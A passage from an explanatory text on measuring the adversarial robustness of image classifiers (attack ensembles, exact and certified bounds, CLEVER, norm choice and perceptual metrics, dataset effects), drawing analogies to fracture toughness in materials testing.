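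A search that misses the smallest perturbation makes a network look tougher than it is. The same researchers compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. Their six networks looked 3.5 to 25 times as robust under the single-step method as under DeepFool. This was partly because they used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of them. The single-step method also reversed a ranking. CaffeNet was more robust than GoogLeNet under DeepFool, but its average relative distance under the single-step method was 0.035, compared with 0.047 for GoogLeNet.

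In some networks, even a good search can miss a small perturbation. Most searches follow the gradient, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each input value, so they fail if a layer of the network makes these slopes zero or erratic. This is known as gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one major conference, found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and developed attacks that get around it.

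### AutoAttack and the attack frontier

Researchers responded by standardizing the search. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack at one fixed ε. It measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search.

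*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tests how much AutoAttack misses. The researchers pooled seven searches, each designed to find the smallest perturbation in one or more norms. They also ran the searches towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, where the method allowed it, from five random starting points. For every image, they kept the smallest perturbation any search found. The robustness curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the tightest upper bound the pool can give.

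Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. Their procedure starts with no searches and repeatedly adds or extends whichever search moves the ensemble furthest toward the frontier per extra query. They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network.

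An attack's score is the area above its robustness curve as a percentage of the area above the frontier, so an attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100. The table shows results for the 13 held-out networks at 12,000 queries. "Matches or beats" means the ensemble found at least as much weakness as AutoAttack did.

| Norm | Mean score of the ensemble | Matches or beats AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matches or beats it at the usual ε | Mean robust accuracy at the usual ε, compared with AutoAttack |
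|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The whole-curve comparison favours the ensembles, because they come from the same pool as the frontier and because Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by joining results at ten values of ε with straight lines. The comparison at the usual ε favours AutoAttack, which is designed for a single ε. The two methods nearly agree under ℓ∞, the most studied norm. They disagreed most under ℓ2, on an ImageNet network with a robust accuracy of 20.3 per cent at ε = 3 according to AutoAttack. The ensemble lowered this to 15.5 per cent by breaking nearly a quarter of the images that had been counted as robust.

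The methods also differ in how many queries they use. AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds, so it used from about 190 to 7,000 queries per image, depending on the network and the norm. With the ensembles, the tester chooses the number of queries. A small number is sometimes enough, because further queries can only lower a robustness curve. If a new network's curve at 4,000 queries is already below an older network's curve at 12,000, the tester can stop, because the new network is less robust than the old one appears to be.

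A network with a score of 99 can have an average distance more than 1 per cent above the frontier's, because the area above the curve extends as far as the most robust image. If the network classifies every unperturbed image correctly, and its most robust image is four times as far from the boundary as the average one, a score of 99 corresponds to an average distance that is 3 per cent too large. This error is still small, but it is measured only against the best results of these seven searches.

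The choice of ε affects rankings far more than the choice of search does. Scionis and colleagues ranked their networks with AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. At the usual ℓ2 ε of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 70 per cent and another had 59 per cent, but the second network was ahead at larger values of ε.

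To rank networks without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any network in their collection achieves on each image. The robustness curve of these distances is the defence frontier, and a network's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier. The two networks have almost the same score, at 59.5 and 60.4 per cent. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the ranking was the same at all three query budgets. Unlike the K_IC of an alloy, the score depends on which other networks are in the collection, so Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed reference collection.

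### Exact answers for small networks

A mixed integer programming solver can sometimes find the true distance. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) did this for networks built from ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The rest of such a network is linear, so only the ReLUs make the problem hard.

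Each ReLU becomes a few linear inequalities and one yes-or-no variable. Suppose that the input x of a unit can only be between −1 and 3 for the perturbations in question. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ x,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ x + (1 − a),  y ≤ 3a,  with a = 0 or 1

The inequalities force y = x if a = 1 and y = 0 if a = 0. A mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, searches for the smallest perturbation that satisfies all the inequalities and changes the decision. If it finishes, its answer is both an upper and a lower bound on the minimum distance. For a fixed ε, the solver can also either find a perturbation no larger than ε that changes the decision or prove that none exists.

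Tjeng and colleagues applied the fixed-ε version to four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different ℓ∞ limit. The table shows how many test images each network gets wrong under the worst perturbation within its limit. The search used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps to increase the network's error while staying within ε.

| ε | Errors found by search | Exact errors | Errors not ruled out by the best earlier proof |
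|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.4 the search missed a fifth of the vulnerable images. It was most likely to miss those whose true distance was close to ε. The earlier proof was even less accurate, but it underestimated the distance, whereas the search overestimated it. When Tjeng and colleagues computed distances for small MNIST networks, the best certified lower bound under ℓ∞ was on average less than half the true distance.

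The method does not scale, because each ReLU that could be either on or off can double the number of cases to check. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The total number of units matters less than the number that the solver cannot settle as on or off in advance. The network trained for ε = 0.1 had 4,804 ReLUs, of which only 121 per image were undecided on average, and an image took 3.5 seconds. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds. A third network had only 500 units, but 298 of them were undecided. The solver often reached its 20-minute limit on this network, so the error is known only to lie between 14 and 31 per cent.

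Tjeng and colleagues verified one CIFAR-10 network with more than 107,000 units, leaving only 0.31 per cent of the images undecided. Its training made it easy to verify, but it misclassified 73 per cent of unperturbed images. Exact verification is therefore best suited to checking the results of searches on small networks.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives lower bounds for networks of any architecture. The tester adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and takes the class that receives the most votes. If p_A is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

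R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can change the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Since 99 per cent of that curve lies below 2.326, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

Brau and colleagues show that this radius is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Averaging over the noise smooths any network, however erratic, so that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The winning class keeps its majority until p_A falls to one half, where Φ⁻¹(p_A) is zero. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p_A) starts at 2.326 and falls by at most 2 per unit, so it can't reach zero within a distance of 1.16. If the tester also knows the runner-up's probability p_B, the radius is (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)], which is larger when the remaining votes are spread over several classes.

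The tester has to estimate p_A by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the tester can be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all receive the same class, the radius rises to only about 1.9.

A more serious limitation for measuring a network is that the certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, whose own boundary may be much closer to the input. This is like testing a coated specimen to measure the toughness of the bare material. The radius also depends on σ, which the tester chooses. A larger σ increases the radius directly but usually lowers p_A, which reduces it. If doubling σ to 1 reduced p_A to 0.8, the radius would fall from 1.16 to 0.84.

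### Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant

For an ordinary deep network, the bound from the margin and the Lipschitz constant is useless because the known upper limit on the constant is far too large. Designers can instead build the network so that the constant is small and known. If no layer increases the distance between two inputs, neither does the whole network, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Designers mainly use orthogonal matrices for this, since they preserve a vector's length. The certified ℓ2 radius is then the logit margin divided by √2, which can be computed from a single run of the network.

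Brau and colleagues compare two such calculations for one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. If a network has a known Lipschitz constant but tiny margins, its certified radii are valid but too small to be useful, so training has to deliberately produce large enough margins.

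The certificate is still only a lower bound, and it is smaller than the true distance wherever the score changes more slowly than the limit allows. Some researchers have designed two-class networks whose score has a slope of exactly 1 near the boundary. In that region the score equals the distance, so there is no gap between the bounds.

The largest networks of this kind are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Earlier designs were slow to train at large sizes because they had to recompute orthogonal matrices from other parameters. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal, and combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting values between them. These changes allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with up to two billion weights.

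| Images | Correct without perturbation | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 68.6% at 0.28; 55.8% at 0.42 |
| ImageNet, trained for a radius of 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
| ImageNet, trained for a radius of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |

The best previous result of this type on ImageNet at a radius of 1 was 14.2 per cent. Certified networks still score well below networks that have only been shown to withstand attacks. In the tests of Scionis and colleagues, the most robust CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2 classified 77 per cent of images correctly at a distance of 0.5, where the certified network would score below 56 per cent. Because these are different networks, the comparison does not show how much of the gap arises because the certified network is less robust and how much because the proof underestimates its robustness.

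The method also does not yet cover every architecture. Attention layers, the main component of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network certified at comparable radii.

Certificates also depend on the software that computes them. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one certifier that reported 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images as robust at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method of computing a layer's maximum stretch approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and makes the certified radius too large.

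### CLEVER, a bound estimated from samples

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score called CLEVER, intended to avoid both the weakness of searches and the heavy computation that proofs require. CLEVER estimates the steepest slope of the margin near an input and divides the margin by that slope. If the slope were exact, the result would be a valid lower bound on the distance within the region sampled.

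To estimate it, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around the input, computed the slope at each point and kept the largest value from each batch. A theorem of extreme-value statistics states that the maximum of many independent samples can follow only three types of distribution, if it settles into a fixed form at all. Only one of them, the reverse Weibull distribution, has an upper end point in every case:

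G(y) = exp{−[(a − y)/b]^c} for y below a

Weng and colleagues fitted a, b and c to the 500 maxima and used the end point a as their estimate of the steepest slope. For nearly all the images they tried, statistical tests did not reject the fit.

The scores were usually below the distances that attacks found, as a lower bound must be, but with many exceptions. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score exceeded the ℓ2 distance found by an attack for 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on the target class. For a small CIFAR-10 network, with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.599, while the average distance found by the attack was 0.262.

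*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the error could be unlimited. Its example is a fragile network with an added first layer that rounds every pixel value to one of 256 levels. The network's decisions hardly change, but its output is now constant almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between levels. Every sampled slope is therefore zero, and the network appears perfectly robust. CLEVER does not strictly apply to this network, because the jumps have no finite slope, so Goodfellow replaced them with very steep ramps, which random points are just as unlikely to hit. Rounding in computer arithmetic can unintentionally have the same effect, which cannot be detected from the score. Because CLEVER only estimates a lower bound on the distance, the true distance can be smaller than the score.

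Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is for designers who know what is inside their network. They can ignore the rounding layer when computing slopes, since its output is almost equal to its input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet network with two masking layers, one that rounded colours and one that compressed the image. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with compression, so masking no longer raised it. This answers the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already conceded that a tester who knows about the masking can remove it. The reply does not help when nobody has noticed the masking, and the score is still an estimate with no guarantee.

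The Weibull distribution also describes the fracture strength of brittle solids, which is set by their weakest link. The scatter formula for ferritic steels is a Weibull distribution with a lower end point of 20. CLEVER uses the mirror image of the Weibull distribution, which has an upper end point. Both draw on extreme value statistics, in which the smallest or largest of many independent values follows a known form whatever the distribution of the individual values.

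The two methods are otherwise different. The randomness in steel is physical, because specimens differ in where their weak spots are, while in CLEVER the network and input are fixed and the randomness comes from the tester's choice of points. A weak spot in steel starts the fracture, but a steep slope in the ball need not lie on any path to the boundary. The steel formula uses the same exponent and lower end point for a wide range of steels, whereas Weng and colleagues fitted all three parameters separately for each image and target class.

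The sampled points were also too far from the image. The ℓ2 tests drew them from a ball of radius 5 around it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in a ball with that many dimensions almost all the volume is near the surface. About 99 per cent of points drawn uniformly would be more than 4.99 from the image. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks found the boundary at average distances of around 0.2, and practically none of the sampled points were that close.

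### Whether there is a standard test

The first of the four requirements was a repeatable test that also identifies invalid results. RobustBench is repeatable for ℓ∞ and somewhat less so for ℓ2. It prescribes the images, the attack and the perturbation limit ε, and a separately designed ensemble of attacks gives nearly the same robust accuracy. Under ℓ∞ the two differ by 0.2 points on average, which compares well with the spread of up to 7 per cent between laboratories measuring K_IC. However, RobustBench reports the share of images still classified correctly under attack at one ε, not a distance.

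The gap between the bounds is a bigger obstacle. It closes for networks small enough for a solver to handle, and some networks built for certification have useful guarantees. For an ordinary large network, the upper bound may be within a few per cent of the true distance, but the lower bound is practically zero, so nothing confirms this. Agreement between searches is weak evidence, because they can all fail for the same reason. Scionis and colleagues pool seven searches that all follow gradients, and they acknowledge that their method does not give faithful results for networks that mask gradients.

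If a K_IC test result fails the validity checks, the test has to be repeated with a larger specimen. The nearest equivalent for a network is to increase the query budget and check whether the result changes. For the ImageNet network on which AutoAttack did worst, tripling the budget lowered robust accuracy under ℓ2 from 16.8 to 15.5 per cent, so the smaller budget was not enough. But this check would not detect gradient masking, because a search that receives no useful gradient finds no more with 12,000 queries than with 4,000. AutoAttack's random search offers some protection against this, though Scionis and colleagues point out that a high score from AutoAttack can still mean either a strong network or a failed attack.

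## How the distance depends on the chosen norm

No fixed factor converts a minimum adversarial perturbation distance from one norm to another, so the choice of norm is more than a matter of convenience. Units of stress do convert by a fixed factor. One MPa is about 145 pounds per square inch for any material, so Griffith's ordinary glass rods, which broke at 24,900 pounds per square inch, broke at about 172 MPa.

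### A fixed factor for each linear classifier

For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, Risse and colleagues prove that the minimum distance in any ℓp norm is

Δ_p(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For w = (3, 4), this gives the divisors already used, 5 for ℓ2 and 7 for ℓ∞. For ℓ1, q is infinite, so the divisor is the largest absolute weight, which is 4.

The proof follows the ℓ2 case. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation δ changes the score by at most ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p, and in every norm some perturbation reaches that limit. In ℓ1, changing only the input value with the largest absolute weight is enough. In ℓ∞, the best perturbation changes every value by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its weight.

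The input x affects only the numerator, which is the same in every norm. The ratio between an input's distances in two norms therefore depends only on w. With w = (3, 4), every input is 7/5 = 1.4 times as far from the boundary in ℓ2 as in ℓ∞, so the ℓ2 robustness curve is the ℓ∞ curve stretched horizontally by a factor of 1.4.

But a second classifier has its own factor. Take w′ = (5, 0) and an input to which both classifiers give a score of 10:

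| Norm | Divisor for w = (3, 4) | Distance | Divisor for w′ = (5, 0) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 1.43 | 5 | 2 |

The two are equally tough in ℓ2, but w is tougher in ℓ1 and w′ is tougher in ℓ∞. A classifier that spreads its weight over many input values is vulnerable to a small change in all of them, while one that relies on a single value is vulnerable to a change in that value. Risse and colleagues also construct two linear classifiers whose robustness curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞, so one is more robust at every ε in ℓ∞, while in ℓ2 which one is more robust depends on ε.

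For a linear classifier with d input values, the ratio of the ℓ2 distance to the ℓ∞ distance ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all weights have the same magnitude. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so two linear classifiers with the same ℓ2 distance can have ℓ∞ distances that differ by a factor of 55. This dependence is still mild, because anyone who knows the weights w can compute the ratio as easily as engineers compute the geometry factor Y in the formula for K, and Y also varies from part to part.

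### Why deep networks have no fixed factor

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so its direction varies from place to place, and so does the factor relating distances in different norms. Göpfert and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier on the plane whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². The point (0, −1) lies directly below the parabola's lowest point, and its distance to the boundary is 1 in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The point (1.21, −0.46) is also at distance 1 in ℓ2, but the nearest stretch of boundary slopes at 45 degrees, so its distance is 1.41 in ℓ1 and 0.71 in ℓ∞. If all the data lie at an ℓ2 distance of 1, the ℓ2 robustness curve jumps from zero to one, while the other two curves rise gradually. Rescaling the distance axis therefore cannot turn the ℓ2 curve into either of the others.

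What remains for any classifier is a pair of inequalities:

Δ_∞ ≤ Δ_2 ≤ √d Δ_∞

Δ_2 ≤ Δ_1 ≤ √d Δ_2

The bounds relating the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances cannot be tightened without knowing more about the classifier, and they become looser as the input dimension d grows. The factor √d between them is 1.41 for two-dimensional inputs, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. If a CIFAR-10 network's ℓ2 distance at some image is 0.5, the usual perturbation limit in that norm, its ℓ∞ distance could be anything from 2.3/255, which is hardly visible, to 127/255, which turns a black value into mid-grey.

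The usual threat models in the two norms, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, each allow perturbations that the other excludes. Changing every value by 8/255 meets the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × 55.4 = 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 meets the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

The inequalities probably exaggerate the problem for typical networks, because they allow for boundaries that depend on a single pixel value. If the weights of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the ℓ2 distance would be close to 44 times the ℓ∞ distance for nearly every such classifier. This may be why the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness curves that Risse and colleagues drew for several CIFAR-10 networks look much alike. However, the ranking of the networks still changed with the norm. At an ℓ∞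 limit of 2/255, a network trained to keep its boundary away from the data in ℓ2 was more robust than one trained for all norms, but at an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 it was less robust.

A perturbation's size in one norm is also a poor guide to what it looks like. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the limit on total change in three ℓ1 attacks and added a cap on the change to any single value. They lowered the cap step by step until the attack lost more than 5 per cent of its successes. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the lowest cap at which the attack kept at least 95 per cent of its successes was 32/255 or less. At that cap, the median attack kept 97 per cent of its successes, although its largest single change had shrunk by 80 per cent.

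In one CIFAR-100 network, the cap on the change to each value could be as low as 2/255. The total ℓ1 change was limited to 4. An attacker can reach that limit by turning four values from black to full brightness, but must change at least 510 values to reach it under the cap. Both kinds of perturbation have the same ℓ1 size, and both fooled the network on more than 97 per cent of the images. An attack that succeeds this often must have needed less than the full limit on many images. Results varied more for adversarially trained networks, and no single cap suited all of them.

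### Do the norms measure the right thing?

Researchers limit the size of a perturbation to keep the image looking the same to a person. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that a small ℓp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for the image to look the same.

Two images can look alike without being close in ℓ2 distance, because a slight rotation or shift changes almost every pixel value. In two examples with small colour photographs, the transformed image looked much like the original but was at least 15.83 away in ℓ2, more than thirty times the usual limit. The largest possible ℓ2 distance between two images of that size is 55.43.

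To show that it is not sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to name the digit or object in an image. Some saw the original images, some saw images altered to fool only a network, and some saw images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well. The figures are the average share of correct answers.

| Norm and images | Size of change | Original | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
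|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result is the clearest. Someone with photo-editing software can turn one digit into another by changing a few well-chosen pixels. The other two results are less relevant to current practice, because their limits are 6 in ℓ2, twelve times the usual value, and 0.1 in ℓ∞, about three times the usual value. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower limits.

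Perturbations of 8/255 sometimes change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classified 73.7 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In some of these the object was unrecognisable, and for 39 per cent of the 727 the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class. If people could correctly classify all the other test images, their average accuracy under this attack would be about 90 per cent. Three raters from the research team are too few for a precise figure, but the attack greatly reduced the accuracy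 of each.

For these images, a changed decision is not clearly an error, so the distance to the boundary no longer measures a weakness. The problem should mostly affect robust networks, since an ordinary network fails at changes too small for a person to notice. Similarly, the toughest metals are the most likely to fail the K_IC validity checks on a specimen of a given size. Bartoldson and colleagues propose a similar check, in which people identify the invalid images so that they can be excluded. Excluding them raised their network's accuracy under attack from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent.

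*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a different fault in the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, which place an MNIST digit closer to digits of other classes than to noisy copies of itself. Goodfellow therefore prefers ℓ∞, but notes that an ℓ∞ limit allows fairly large perturbations in the other norms.

### Distances meant to replace the norms

SSIM, an early replacement for the norms, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and gives 1 for identical images. Like the norms, it can rate similar images as far apart and different images as close. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.36 between a photograph and a slightly transformed copy, but 0.89 between photographs of two different animals.

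Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list transport distances among the alternatives. These treat an image as a distribution of brightness and measure the work needed to rearrange it, which is the amount of brightness moved times the distance it moves. If a single white dot on a black background moves by one pixel, the change is 2 in ℓ1, 1.41 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. If it moves by ten pixels, the three norms stay the same, but the transport distance grows from 1 to 10. Transport distances suit small shifts and rotations, but not changes in overall brightness, which alter the total amount and so require an extra rule in the definition.

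Learned perceptual distances use a neural network as the measuring instrument. The best known is LPIPS. It feeds both images into an image network, collects the outputs of the internal layers, scales them to a common size, and takes the ℓ2 distance between the two resulting lists:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

where φ(x) is the scaled list for image x. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested LPIPS against human judgement. They showed people an ImageNet photograph and a perturbed copy, one after the other for a second each, and asked whether the two were the same. The perturbations came from seven kinds of attack, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, recolouring and small spatial distortions, each at three strengths.

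When LPIPS was computed with AlexNet, an early image network, its correlation with the share of people who noticed a difference was 0.94. LPIPS also gave similar values to different kinds of perturbation that people noticed about equally often, whereas their ℓp sizes varied widely. LPIPS is therefore the closest of these measures to a common unit. However, the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it does not show that LPIPS is accurate for a single image, and a minimum distance is defined for a single image.

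In the same study, Laidlaw and colleagues offered a more modest conversion. They grouped attack strengths into small, medium and large, so that all attacks with the same label were about equally visible. A tester can use a table of these groups to choose comparable limits in different norms while still using those norms. The table holds for one collection of photographs and for perturbations made against particular networks, and it matches attacks by visibility rather than by their effect on a network.

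Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, avoid the second network. Their measure, projected displacement, asks how far a perturbation moves an image towards training images of other classes:

d(x, δ) = max over u of [ max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u) ]

Each u is a unit vector pointing from x to a training image of another class, and g is half the distance to that image. A perturbation that goes halfway to an image of another class therefore scores at least 1, whatever its norm. Muthukumar and colleagues applied 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. No ℓ∞ limit could exclude changes that turn one class into another without also excluding many harmless corruptions. Suitable limits did exist for projected displacement and for DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on human judgements.

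Projected displacement misses many possible changes to an image when it is used to measure minimum adversarial distance. It uses 50 training images from each of the 999 other classes, which gives 49,950 directions, while an image has 150,528 values. At least 100,000 dimensions are therefore perpendicular to all of those directions, and a perturbation confined to them has a projected displacement of zero. If such a perturbation fools a network, the network's minimum distance is zero, no matter how large the perturbation had to be.

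### Measuring one network with another

A distance measured with LPIPS depends on a second network, such as AlexNet, as well as the one being tested. A hardness test also depends on a second object, the indenter, and laboratories get consistent results because they all use the kind that the standard prescribes. Researchers could likewise agree on one copy of AlexNet, which would make the distance as well defined as an ℓ2 length.

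The objection is stronger when the metric can be fooled. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that adversarial perturbations fool LPIPS and DreamSim as they fool other networks. An attacker who searches for the smallest LPIPS distance that changes a decision will tend to find perturbations whose size LPIPS underestimates. A correlation of 0.94 on perturbations from existing attacks does little to rule this out, because a search for the minimum favours perturbations that depart from the correlation.

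Researchers have built perceptual metrics that are more robust to adversarial attack. R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS. LipSim imitates DreamSim with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1, so a tiny change to an image cannot produce a large perceptual distance. However, a Lipschitz limit does not prevent a large visible change from registering as a small distance, which is the dangerous error when measuring a minimum distance.

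Laidlaw and colleagues also try a version in which φ comes from the tested network itself. This removes the need for a second network, but each network then has its own distance metric, so the distances of two networks are no longer comparable.

### How much the comparison with toughness suffers

Because the distance depends on the norm, no single number describes a network's resistance to every kind of small change. Fracture toughness is similarly limited, since K_IC applies only to mode I loading. A tester can measure the distance in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and report all three values, much as a laboratory reports separate toughness values for different crack directions in a rolled plate.

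The comparison is weaker on the third requirement, because networks lack a conversion rule. Metals have the mixed-mode formula, but for a CIFAR-10 network the norm inequalities give only a range whose ends differ by a factor of 55. A local rule may be more precise. The boundary near a single image is often close to flat, so a tester could use the slopes of the margin at the nearest boundary point as w in the linear formula. This should work if the nearest boundary points in both norms lie on the same flat stretch, but it would give a separate conversion factor for each image.

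Choosing the norm is the harder problem in practice. An engineer can use the loads on a part to calculate how much each mode contributes at a crack. No comparable calculation shows whether to use ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ for a camera that is slightly rotated or has a dirty lens. The rotated photographs were far outside the usual limits in every norm that Sharif and colleagues checked.

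## How the distance depends on the data

A network's minimum adversarial distances depend on the inputs as well as on the network. Some of this dependence has nothing to do with training. If two images of different classes are nearly identical, any network that classifies both correctly must have a decision boundary close to both.

### How far apart the classes lie

The inter-class distance of an image is its distance to the nearest image of another class. Risse and colleagues computed it for several datasets, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In the table, the smallest distance is between the closest two images of different classes, and the largest is for the image farthest from any other class. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and the traffic sign dataset contains German signs in 43 classes.

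| Dataset | Smallest, ℓ∞ | Largest, ℓ∞ | Smallest, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 3.61 |
| Traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

If two images of different classes are an ℓ∞ distance D apart, the image halfway between them is D/2 from each. A classifier can give that image only one class, so once the allowed perturbation ε reaches D/2, it must fail on at least one of the two. The conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore begins at D/2, rather than at D as Risse and colleagues expect. For the closest pair in MNIST, D/2 is 0.44, so a network could in principle resist every perturbation of 0.3 on every image in the sample. For the closest pair of traffic signs, it is only 0.035. With perturbations of 0.3, an attacker could replace some signs with a photograph of a different sign, so no network can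 be both accurate and robust at that size.

This ceiling explains only part of the differences between datasets. For CIFAR-10 it is about 34/255, more than four times the usual limit of 8/255, yet the network of Bartoldson and colleagues failed on about a quarter of images at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also found a wider gap in robustness between CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST than they expected from the inter-class distances. The order of the datasets also depends on the norm. The closest classes in CIFAR-10 are farther apart than those in MNIST in ℓ2, but much closer together in ℓ∞.

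### The same pictures with different robustness

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) shows that robustness can change even when the ordinary task stays equally difficult. Suppose each input has d values between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the class depends on whether the first value exceeds one half. A classifier with its boundary at one half is always right, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can fool it on a fraction 2ε of the inputs.

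Now rearrange the inputs, without losing any information, so that the class depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds one half. A perfect classifier still exists. But the average of many random values is nearly always close to one half, and the attacker can move it by ε by shifting every value in the same direction. The share of failures is now at least

1 − 1/(4dε²)

For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the attacker succeeds on 6 per cent of inputs in the first case and on at least 92 per cent in the second.

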